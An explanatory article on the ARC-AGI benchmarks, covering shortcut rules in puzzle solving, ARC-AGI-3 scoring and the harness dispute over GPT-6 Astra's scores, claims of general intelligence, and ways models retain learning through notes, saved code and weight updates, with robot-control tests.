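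Synthetic puzzles make it much easier for a model to become familiar with ARC's puzzles. Researchers have written programs that generate endless new examples of each of the 400 public training puzzles. A newer collection, ARC-TGI, has 461 such generators, 26 of which imitate public evaluation puzzles. A generator can also introduce shortcuts, for example by always drawing the largest shape first and on the left, so ARC-TGI's generators reject ambiguous puzzles.

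Nishat and colleagues trained their small models on ARC-TGI, but even the best one solved hardly any of the original evaluation puzzles. A test made from the puzzle families it trained on would have greatly overstated its ability. The winner of the 2025 competition also relied on synthetic puzzles and still solved 24% of the private tasks, but it trained its model further on each task's own examples before answering, so the synthetic puzzles weren't the only reason for its score.

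*ARC Prize 2025* argues more broadly that reasoning models are reliable only when their training covers the knowledge a task needs and they can check their answers, and that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. The first claim fits the results in *PotARCin*, where GPT-5.4's score on output grids fell from 84% on public puzzles to 31% on new ones. But Beger and colleagues estimate that their new puzzles are also harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, so unfamiliarity accounts for only some of the fall. The second claim is too strong, since people who played the video game without its familiar cues took about ten times as long to finish it.

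### What remains of the high scores?

The evidence of shortcuts comes mainly from models that got between half and three-quarters of the grids right. Higher scores leave less room for them. Suppose a model finds the intended rule for a share *q* of the puzzles and uses a shortcut on all the others, and that shortcuts succeed 55% of the time, as o3's did. Its score would be

*q* + 0.55 × (1 − *q*)

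GPT-6.2's score of 95.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles gives a *q* of about 91%. This estimate is crude. Two attempts per puzzle would make shortcuts succeed more often, and the more complicated puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 would probably make them succeed less often. Still, to reach such a score without the intended rules, a model would need shortcuts that nearly always work. Some shortcuts do always work, like Claude's rule for overlapping shapes, and no score on the same kind of test grid would reveal them.

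An unintended rule can still be valid, since "intended" means only that the designers had it in mind. A model whose rule fits every example has met the puzzle's requirements. The problem with such rules is practical. A rule about colour numbers stops working when someone renumbers the colours, which a person who asked the model for help would not expect.

People practise too, as defenders of the models can point out. Someone who has done many puzzles knows that "find the odd one out" is worth trying, and nobody calls that contamination. A model that learns general ideas from public puzzles has also learned something useful. But what models learn from practice seems more specific than what people learn. Swapping ten digits for ten symbols lowered GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1 by about 14 points, whereas experience with puzzles had no clear relation to success in ARC Prize's tests of 407 people.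 Puzzles in a format that nobody has practised would be a better test of both people and models, and ARC Prize changed the format completely for ARC-AGI-3.

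## Can models work out an unfamiliar environment as quickly as people?

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player has to gather evidence by acting, whereas ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come with worked examples that give the solver all the evidence from the start. The game screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, select a cell or undo the last move. Nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. ARC Prize's prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and after that contains only instructions on how to reply.

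Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. The 25 public games have 183 levels, about seven each, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on having AI agents write programs that describe unknown environments. The first level of a game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones. ARC Prize gives the games codes such as ls20 because a title might reveal the goal.

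Here is an invented level. A blue block stands on the left, a yellow ring on the right, and a wall between them. It requires the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test:

- Exploration. The player presses keys to see what they do. Three of them move the block up, down and right, one changes its colour, and one makes the wall vanish.
- Modelling. The player turns these observations into rules that predict what will happen, such as that the wall comes back after two turns.
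- Goal-setting. The player guesses that the block belongs inside the ring.
- Planning and execution. The player works out that the block has to be close to the wall before the wall vanishes, and moves accordingly.

Someone who knew the rules could finish in six moves by moving right twice, removing the wall and moving right three times. A newcomer might take ten. They could spend three moves on the up, down and colour keys, remove the wall too early, and move right twice and find it back in place. They would then need four more moves to finish.

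ARC Prize rejected levels that random key presses would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, but was more lenient with introductory levels. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries. ARC Prize also checked that the games differed from each other. If one program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too alike. The 110 hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules.

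### The scoring rule

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize compares its moves with a human baseline and squares the result:

level score = (baseline moves / model's moves)²

Suppose the baseline is ten moves.

| Model's moves | Baseline / model's moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 115%, the maximum |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

Without the squaring, a model that took twice as many moves as a person would still get half the credit, which ARC Prize thought too generous. The maximum stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. *ARC-AGI-3* gives this maximum as 115% in its text, but its printed formula squares 1.15, which would allow 132%.

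In practice, a model wouldn't get to make 100 moves on this level, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model that uses five times the baseline, here 50 moves. It calls the effect on scores negligible. That is true of the level itself, since a model that finished in exactly 50 moves would get only 4%. But if stopping the model also ends the game, a model that started slowly would miss later levels that it might have played well.

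Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a model needs 8, 20 and 10 moves on the first three levels, each with a baseline of ten, and never finishes the fourth. With the 115% maximum, its score for the game is

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 15 = 31%

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which in this case is 6/15, or 40%. The overall result is the average score across all games.

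Extra credit on one level can make up for wasted moves on another. A model that scored 115% on each of the first four levels and used twice the baseline number of moves on the last would score 85% overall, compared with 75% if it had only matched the baseline on the first four. A total near 100% therefore doesn't mean a model matched people on every level.

The median baseline includes only people who finished the level, so on a hard level it reflects the better players. If the number of finishers is even, it uses the slower of the middle two. The launch rules gave no extra credit for beating the baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize added extra credit in April 2026, when it changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that the median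 and the squared penalty were still in use in November.

### Scores below 1%

The best model at launch scored 0.37% under the original rule. Under the revised rule, the four models that ARC Prize had tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. A model could score 0.5% by matching people on the introductory level of one game in seven and completing no other levels.

ARC Prize can replay every move alongside the reasoning the model wrote at the time. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff reviewed 160 runs by these two newer models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

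The most common error was working out what one action did but not how the whole game worked. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives an example from the game cd82. Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one key rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours paint. It never worked out that it had to line up the container and then dip it to reproduce a picture in the corner of the screen. In another game, cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place an object by move 23, but then aimed for the wrong target and began tracking a progress bar that didn't exist.

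The models also misidentified new games as old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 misidentified ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves on the wrong rules. Prior knowledge misleads people too, as in the game with the princess, but a person who knows Breakout would be unlikely to confuse it with ls20.

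In other cases, a model dropped a correct idea, or settled on a wrong one and couldn't abandon it. These are errors in drawing conclusions from evidence that the model often already had.

Memory was also a problem. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so fifty screens take more than 200,000 numbers to write out, and a model that keeps every screen soon runs out of room. A team at Duke University built a harness, the software around a model, that stores the history of play and lets the model search it by writing Python code. Researchers developed harnesses for ARC Prize using three public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the full public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke one. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

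ARC Prize concludes from this that the models could read the grids and use the controls, because they could play well with the right help. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues instead that results on these games depend more on perception than on planning. Both could be partly right, since code that searches the history may also help a model see what changed on the screen.

ARC Prize also concludes that a harness designed around known games doesn't help on unfamiliar ones. The example supports this less well than ARC Prize suggests, because TR87 isn't one of the three games that ARC Prize lists as known to the researchers (ls20, ft09 and vc33). The harness therefore apparently worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another.

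### From 1.5% to 99.9% in one summer

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly from the middle of 2026. Alberto reports 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 18 times the score of GPT-5.5 from three months earlier. He noted that if the trend continued, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, also in July.

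GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. The same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window.

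| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning lowered the cost here, although it usually raises it, because a model that reasons more about each move finishes a game in fewer moves and so processes fewer screens. The extra reasoning also raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness, but made almost no difference to the score with the adapter.

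ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and used its own shorthand to track the state of the game and plan moves. In a game called s5i5, one of its notes began "L8: hub q2", giving the level and the direction of a central part, and then listed the lengths of the mechanisms. A line like this can replace a screen of 4,096 cells. The notes also describe how the parts of the game work together, not just what each key does, which addresses the weakness ARC Prize had seen in Opus 4.7.

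Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's summary doesn't specify which harness this figure is from, but it must be from the adapter runs, because a model that beat the median on 96% of levels would score above 90% even if all its failures were on the last levels of games, which count the most.

### Which number measures the model?

The argument about harnesses had begun in July. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when it used the company's latest API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model, with two additional settings, compared with ARC Prize's figure of 7.8%. Chollet replied that ARC Prize would not accept a harness built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. But he considered general settings fair if every API user could use them and OpenAI had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder read this as a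 concession that ARC Prize's own test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Under Chollet's distinction, the case for the higher Astra score is fairly strong. Preserving reasoning between requests is useful for any long task, and the adapter gives the model no information about the games. The people who set the human baseline could also remember their earlier thinking, which the Standard harness prevents the model from doing. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside commercial models.

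The argument for using the lower score is that every model gets the same minimal interface. Each company's adapter works differently, so comparing two companies' models with their own adapters would also compare the adapters. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although one figure came from the adapter and the other from the Standard harness. The reasoning that the adapter preserves is also hidden from researchers, which would make a study like the one of the 160 runs harder to do.

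Constantin's strongest evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. In the cases solved in both harnesses, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times faster. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping a record of the game. This suggests that the Standard harness partly measures how well a model plays when it loses earlier information.

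But the title of Constantin's article goes too far, as the scores of the older model show:

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the provider's settings added 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Moving from Sol to Astra added 55 points with the Standard harness and 62 with the provider's settings, so the model mattered more than the harness, even in this comparison. The comparison is rough because the 38.3% is OpenAI's own figure and its settings may not have matched the adapter exactly.

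The higher score seems better for judging whether a machine can learn a new game in as few moves as a person, while the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies.

### The results of 4 December

Faisal reports the scores that ARC Prize announced at the end of its 2026 competition.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
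| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, but Claude Fable 5.2 led by 11 points on the test with the same conditions for every company. Gemini had the largest difference between its scores on the two harnesses, at nearly 48 points. On the Standard harness, Gemini scored lower than the September version of Astra.

Competition entries run offline on hidden games, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports a limit of one graphics processor and nine hours. If that covers 55 games, each gets about ten minutes, not much more than the 7.4 minutes a typical human attempt takes. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Fields Model, which won the ARC-AGI-2 contest, finished 1.40 points behind in a field of 4,923 teams, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. NVIDIA's team came third,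 with about 59%.

Tufa Labs had also won a small trial competition in the summer of 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. Its entry was a network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen and explored as widely as possible so that it might win by chance. By mid-2026 Tufa Labs was using an agent that wrote code and ran on an open Qwen model. This agent won ARC Prize's first milestone award for ARC-AGI-3.

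The winning score of 72.56% is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness, but the two aren't directly comparable because the games were different and developers build competition entries specifically for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize tries to exclude such systems from its official leaderboard. Even so, the winning entry ran on a single processor, which shows that a system doesn't need a large company's computers to do well at these games.

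Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper contest for a method that stores everything a model has seen and done in a game and lets the model search this record with code. Fox was also on the Duke team whose harness scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

### Moves count, but computation doesn't

ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game. Between actions, a model can reason for any length of time, run code and discard bad ideas without lowering its score. ARC Prize chose actions as a single measure because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines, and because a system that tries everything will use a lot of them.

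This scoring rule measures how much evidence a player needs, which is close to what Chollet meant by experience, but the number of moves also depends on planning. Suppose the shortest solution to a level is six moves, and the median person takes ten because they spend two learning a new rule and two on a detour. A model that spends three moves learning the rule and then takes the shortest route finishes in nine. It scores above 100%, although it took more moves than the person to learn the rule.

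A model that has worked out the rules can test whole plans in its reasoning, or in code if it has that tool, before it moves. People can plan too, but ARC Prize asked them to stop after 20 minutes on a game and paid them for finishing, not for using fewer moves. Some restarted levels to solve them more efficiently, but the human baseline probably still overstates how many moves people need when they try to use as few as possible.

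So Astra's result on 96% of levels is good evidence that it can learn a game from about as little interaction as a person, but weaker evidence that it learns faster. A fairer comparison would separate the moves a player uses to find out the rules from those used to reach the goal. ARC Prize already estimates the shortest solution for a player who knows the rules, but its score uses only the total number of moves.

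ARC Prize's leaderboard lists the cost of computation beside each score. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. People in ARC Prize's tests played about nine games per session and earned less than $20 per game, so by this measure Astra cost roughly 18 times as much as a person.

### Claims of general intelligence

OpenAI said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of a "new era of artificial general intelligence", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-6 Astra too good*. Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, but Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no specific definition or further evidence.

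ARC Prize was more careful and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's post that Astra had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3 and was a step change in how efficiently a model learns. Not calling Astra AGI is consistent with ARC Prize's definition, which covers every skill that a person can learn. ARC-AGI-3 tests one kind of skill, learning small games with simple controls, clear rules and a definite end. Reaching human level on it is therefore necessary to meet the definition, but not sufficient. ARC Prize expects to release a fourth version of the benchmark in early 2027.

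Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models, also thought the result was a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) writes that he felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra's notes look like such models. He objects to treating the score as proof of AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He suspects that Astra works best where its answers can be checked.

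Astra learned nearly all of the hidden games, whose rules mostly differ from those of the public games, which is some evidence of robustness. But every game has a clear signal for success, and Marcus expects models to do well under that condition. One company's model also fell from 99.9% to 62.7% when it lost its working memory, which shows that the ability depends on how people run the model.

It is also unclear how much Astra practised before the test. ARC Prize suspects that practice on similar tasks raised scores on the earlier versions, so it made the hidden games unlike the public ones to make such practice less helpful. Developers can still generate large numbers of new games for a model to practise on, and ARC Prize tests commercial models without seeing their training data. A model that has practised on a million generated games may need as many moves in a new game as a person who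 has played a few dozen. They would get the same score, but under Chollet's formula the person would be the more efficient learner.

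## Does what a model learns at test time last, and does it carry over to other tasks?

A person who works out the rules of a game on Monday will usually play it better on Tuesday. GPT-6 Astra learned nearly all of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, but by default it would start a new run without anything it had learned in earlier ones. It kept what it had worked out in its notes and hidden reasoning, which last for only one run, and its weights never changed. Systems that train on each puzzle do change their weights, but they usually discard the changes before the next puzzle.

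Forgetting what a model learned on one task matters little in the ARC competitions, because the puzzles have little to do with each other. It matters more in ordinary work, where the same customers, tools and mistakes keep coming back.

Developers still have reasons to leave a commercial model's weights unchanged. Millions of people use the same weights, so anything the model learned from one customer would be passed on to all the others, even if it was wrong or private. Giving each customer a full copy would avoid this, but a copy with a few hundred billion weights takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Small additions like those of LoRA would take up far less space, though someone would have to check what each one had learned.

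### Written notes

The simplest way to make learning last is for the model to write what it learned to a file when it finishes a task. The software around the model stores the file and adds the useful parts to the prompt when a similar task comes up. The weights stay the same, and because the notes are ordinary text, a different model can read them.

Agno, a company that sells software for building AI agents, tried this on ARC-AGI-3 games. It gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small, cheap model, notes from GPT-5.6.

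| Player | Score | Output tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, with notes | 100 | 80,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, without notes | 37.3 | 195,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, with notes from GPT-5.6 | 96.4 | 65,000 |

If Agno used ARC Prize's squared scoring and the small model finished every level at a steady pace, its score of 37.3 without the notes means it took about 64% more moves than the human baseline, and its score of 96.4 with them means about 2% more. The notes would then have cut its moves by 38%. If it had been failing levels without the notes, they instead helped it get further into the games.

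This is a vendor's test of an idea it sells, but the result is plausible. What it shows about learning depends on what was in the notes. In the invented level with the block and the ring, a note that one key removes the wall for two turns would preserve a skill and help a great deal, but only in that game. A note to try every key once before heading for a target could carry over to any game.

### Saved programs

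A model has to read its notes and apply them correctly every time, while a saved program does the same thing on every run. Some of the clearest results with saved programs come from robots.

*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports a test in which Robocurve, a startup that tests AI models on real robots, had OpenAI's Astra stand three bottles upright with robot arms. With the original controls, Astra repeatedly had to wait for its next response between movements. Robocurve then added tools, developed through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that let Astra change the speed of a movement and send several commands at once. Both versions were allowed the same number of calls to the model.

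| | Original controls | With the new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The test was small, with ten attempts each, but all five failures were among the original attempts, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the tools had made no difference. The model did not change, so the improvement is all in the code, which can be reused for the next task on the same arms. However, the tools mostly removed waiting, so this is better evidence that saved code makes a model faster than that the model learned something about bottles.

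*Robotics Harness Optimization* goes further in replacing reasoning at test time with stored code. It builds on CaP-X, a framework from Nvidia, UC Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which language models control robots by writing programs. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, none of the twelve leading models first tested in CaP-X could match human-written programs in a single attempt. An agent called CaP-Agent0 did much better by revising its code during the task, with up to 66 model calls per attempt. It succeeded 68.3% of the time, compared with 24% without the repeated revision. *Robotics Harness Optimization* revises its code on training tasks, then freezes it. At test time the system writes its program once, without corrections, and succeeds 70.0% of the time without any human demonstrations.

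The score is about the same as CaP-Agent0's, and the robot no longer has to wait for a model to rewrite its program. The method makes learning last by moving it to before test time and freezing the code, so the code can't improve while the robot works.

The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, a project in which coding agents keep improving how real robots are trained. The agents first use a few minutes of example video and some human feedback to build a way to reset the robot's workspace and a program that recognises success. They then read research papers, change the robot's training code, try the result and keep what works. Eight agents, each with its own robot station, share their successful training recipes through Git, a tool for tracking versions of code.

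The agents reached success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as cutting a cable tie. One agent needed about five hours to learn to slide a T-shaped block into position with full success. Eight agents learning from each other needed only about two hours, but that adds up to about sixteen robot-hours. A person would need far less than five hours of practice to push a block into place, so ENPIRE shows that a skill can last and spread, but not that a robot can learn it from a few examples.

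### Lasting changes to the weights

Weight updates last if nobody undoes them. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) at MIT built a system called SEAL, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, in which a language model writes its own training material. One round goes like this:

1. The model reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of facts that follow from the passage.
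2. The software trains a copy of the model on that text.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits whose copies answered best, so the model gets better at writing them.

A model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no update, 33.5% after training on the passage itself, and 47.0% after training on its self-edits, which restate the passage. But when the researchers applied one update after another, the model got worse at questions about the earlier passages.

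When a neural network is trained on something new, it can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after they trained a small network on sums that add one and then on sums that add two. The network learned the second set but lost the first.

A network with two weights is enough to show why learning a new example can cause forgetting. Suppose its output is *a* × *x* + *b* × *y*, and it has learned that *x* = 1, *y* = 1 should give 2, with both weights at 1. It then trains on a new example, in which *x* = 1, *y* = 0 should give 3. Because *y* is zero, *b* has no effect on the error, so gradient descent changes only *a*, moving it to 3. The new answer is right, but the old one has gone from 2 to 4. The weights *a* = 3 and *b* = −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new example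 alone doesn't lead to them.

Mixing the old examples into the new training does find weights that suit both tasks. This is a dependable remedy, but it requires keeping the old examples and training on them again. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task. In the two-weight network, a penalty as strong as the error on the new example would stop *a* halfway, at 2. The network would then answer 3 to the old question and 2 to the new one, each off by one. Large networks have much more room for weights that suit both tasks, so the penalty can work considerably better there.

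Developers can also keep a separate LoRA addition for each task. This prevents new learning from overwriting old, but the software has to know which addition to load, and nothing learned on one task carries over to another.

### Is learning on the job the main gap?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in a June 2025 essay that it matters whether a model keeps what it learns. He imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one try each. Whenever a student fails, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next one, who has never touched a saxophone. Patel thought this could never work, and that people have to teach language models in roughly this way. In his view, people are useful at work mostly because they get better at a job while doing it.

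Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was less worried when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He thought that broad training and a prompt of about a million tokens might together cover most of what is needed, since a person would take days or weeks to read that much.

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Someone who reads and hears 20,000 words in a working day gets through that in under eight weeks, so the prompt could hold a nearly complete record of a new employee's first two months. Notes can cover a much longer period in the same space, because they keep the conclusions and drop the rest. But whoever writes them has to know what will matter later, and a new employee often doesn't.

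GPT-5.6 Sol did about five times better on ARC-AGI-3 once it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier moves, so much of its apparent failure to learn came from losing that information. But a model can't always use the information in its prompt, as the low scores on CL-bench showed.

External memory seems to be enough for skills that someone can write down, such as the rules of a game or the way a company files its invoices. None of these experiments follows a system through months of work on one job, so they don't refute Patel. His saxophone example is also a deliberately hard case, since much of playing an instrument is difficult to put into words. The most similar skill in recent tests is controlling a robot's body.

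### Unfamiliar rooms and robot bodies

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a test that comes close to measuring whether a skill lasts and carries over. As Laurente-Ticong describes it, nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot, while separate software kept the robot balanced. Each model got five practice runs at each task and could save instructions for later. It then had to do the task in unfamiliar scenes with a different room layout and lighting.

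GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, up from 46.1 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5, up from 29.1 for Claude Fable 5.1. All nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse.

The models did far worse when the robot had to pick something up. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts. If it succeeded every time at its four best tasks, it completed only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six.

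Five practice runs were not enough to learn to grasp. The scores don't show how much the practice helped with the other tasks, since a model may have been able to cross a warehouse on its first try. To measure that, the same models would also have to be tested without practice.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when Claude Opus 4.7 controlled a robot dog. The model was consistent over three repeats of the tasks it could do. Anthropic had made no special effort on robotics and attributes the progress to general improvements in its models. But the model was weak at watching the effect of one movement and correcting the next. People steering the robots by hand could do this with some practice.

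This suggests two kinds of transfer. What a model learned from text and code in training carries over to robots, to a degree that surprised specialists. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra briefly led a ranking of robot-control models, ahead of systems built for the purpose. An OpenAI employee also had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the result was very good after five rounds. A person might improve in a similar way over a few attempts, though people tend to post the demonstrations that worked.

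There is much less evidence that a model can take what it learned on one physical task and use it on the next. Speed is also a problem, since Astra stops for seconds to think between movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that it is too slow to react to sudden changes and too large to run on board a robot. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks a single large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement. Robocurve's results with bottles give his view some support, because better control tools cut the time by three quarters without any change to the model.

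BuilderBench, from Princeton, tests learning by experiment more directly. An agent has to learn to control a simulated robot and build a given structure out of blocks. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* reports that agents based on models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash put some blocks in the right place but failed the hard tasks. Those tasks require an agent to come up with new hypotheses and run experiments to gain information, abilities the researchers found "largely absent". Both models date from around the end of 2025, and Astra has since done something similar well in ARC-AGI-3, so the result may not hold for current models.

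### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, will also require solvers to create new ideas instead of applying known ones, to target what the organisers call the invention gap. Case and Danger, who have sketched how their symbolic solver might approach the test, describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

In all three earlier versions, the person who made a task already knew the rule, and the solver had to find it. The puzzles in the first version test whether a solver can learn a small skill efficiently, but they aren't open-ended, because each has one correct grid. Yet when ARC Prize launched in 2024, it called that version, ARC-AGI, the only test of general intelligence, by which it meant the ability to acquire new skills efficiently and solve "novel, open-ended problems". By building a separate test for invention, ARC Prize in effect concedes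 that the earlier ones didn't cover it.

The same launch post already wanted AI that could "discover and invent alongside humans", at a time when the best systems still failed most of the first test's puzzles. Asking for invention now therefore doesn't necessarily mean that ARC Prize is raising its standard because models met the old one. It is harder to say whether invention belongs in the comparison with people. ARC Prize defines general intelligence by learning efficiency, and most people learn quickly all their lives without producing an idea that is new to the world. ARC Prize has also kept only tasks that ordinary people can solve. If it keeps that rule, ARC-AGI-4 will have to ask for invention on an everyday scale, like finding a new use for a familiar tool. If it asks for ideas that nobody has had, its human baseline will have to come from experts, and a low score will no longer show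 that a model falls short of an ordinary person.

The organisers take their examples of recent progress from mathematics. According to Faisal, they think leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. They cite OpenAI's reported proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids under an outside force, and a Riemann hypothesis proof that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. If the second proof settles the hypothesis itself, it would be among the greatest results in the history of mathematics, but a line in a short news item is weak evidence for that. ARC Prize believes this work draws on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3.

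On this view, people would still choose the problem and decide what counts as a solution. These tasks are hard to separate from solving the problem, though, because a proof that mathematicians have missed for decades may itself need a new idea. Inventions are also hard to assess. Case and Danger had a version of their solver rediscover known equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements. Known answers make such a test easy to mark, but they may also have been in a language model's training data. An idea that nobody has had can't be in the training data, but a marker then needs some way to recognise that it is good.
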